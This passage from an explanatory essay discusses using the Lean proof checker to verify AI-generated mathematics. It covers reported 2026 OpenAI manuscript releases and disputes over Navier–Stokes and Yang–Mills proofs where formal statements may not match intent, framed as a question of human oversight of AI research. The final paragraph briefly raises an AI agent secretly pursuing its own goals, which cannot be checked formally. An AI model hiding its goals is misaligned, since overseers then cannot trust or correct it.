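In mathematics, a machine can sometimes do all of that checking. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs so explicit that a computer can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. This is like factored evaluation with a judge that almost never makes mistakes. Even if a proof has a million steps, there is no risk that a tired reviewer will reject a sound step. An obfuscated argument can't succeed either, because nobody can complete a formal proof of a false statement unless the checker or its basic assumptions are faulty.

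On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

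OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes the withdrawal to a sign error in a proof and reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the majority that Lean hasn't checked.

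Machine checking is especially useful for a release of this size. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. A computer can check hundreds of formal proofs without using any of the reviewers' time.

Lean can also check a proof that nobody understands. According to Infobae, one mathematician couldn't follow the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. If that result had a Lean proof, he could still be confident that the formal statement was true. This is an exception to premise 3, because people could accept a superhuman answer without being able to judge the reasoning behind it.

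But someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, a famous unsolved problem. An AI system writes the formal statement as "for every number n, there are primes p and q, both larger than n, that differ by at most two". Because p and q can be the same prime, with a difference of zero, the statement means only that there are infinitely many primes, which the ancient Greeks knew. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this weaker statement.

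A careful reader can catch that mistake in one line. Research mathematics is harder to check because a statement may depend on many definitions, any of which could be slightly wrong. Separately from the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI recently made claims about two of the most famous open problems that illustrate this difficulty.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. It released a written paper and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that the two don't match. For instance, one lemma has a stronger estimate in the written paper than in the Lean code. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

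The mismatch may not affect the main result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, a Cambridge mathematician who led a study of the mismatch, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, people can trust the conclusion, but anyone who reads the paper to learn why it is true may be studying an argument that no machine has checked.

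The second dispute is about the conclusion itself. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes. The post is one hostile critic's view, and it reports that the committee affirmed the result. But even if every line of the code is correct, Lean can't settle this disagreement, because that takes people who know what the prize problem requires.

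With mechanical checking, people no longer need expertise to judge the steps of a proof, but they still need it to judge the statement being proved. This is usually a very good trade, since a statement and its definitions tend to be far shorter than the proof. Like the website user, people still have to make sure that a specification matches their intentions, but here they need to know enough mathematics to read it.

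The trade works only for claims that someone can state formally. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program never shows one customer another customer's data. Nobody knows how to write "this AI agent is not secretly pursuing its own goals" in Lean, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to judge that by weighing many uncertain results together. The bookkeeper's question isn't formal either. A computer could confirm that the evidence is admissible if the landlord disputes control of the stairs, but someone still has to read what he said and decide whether he disputes it.
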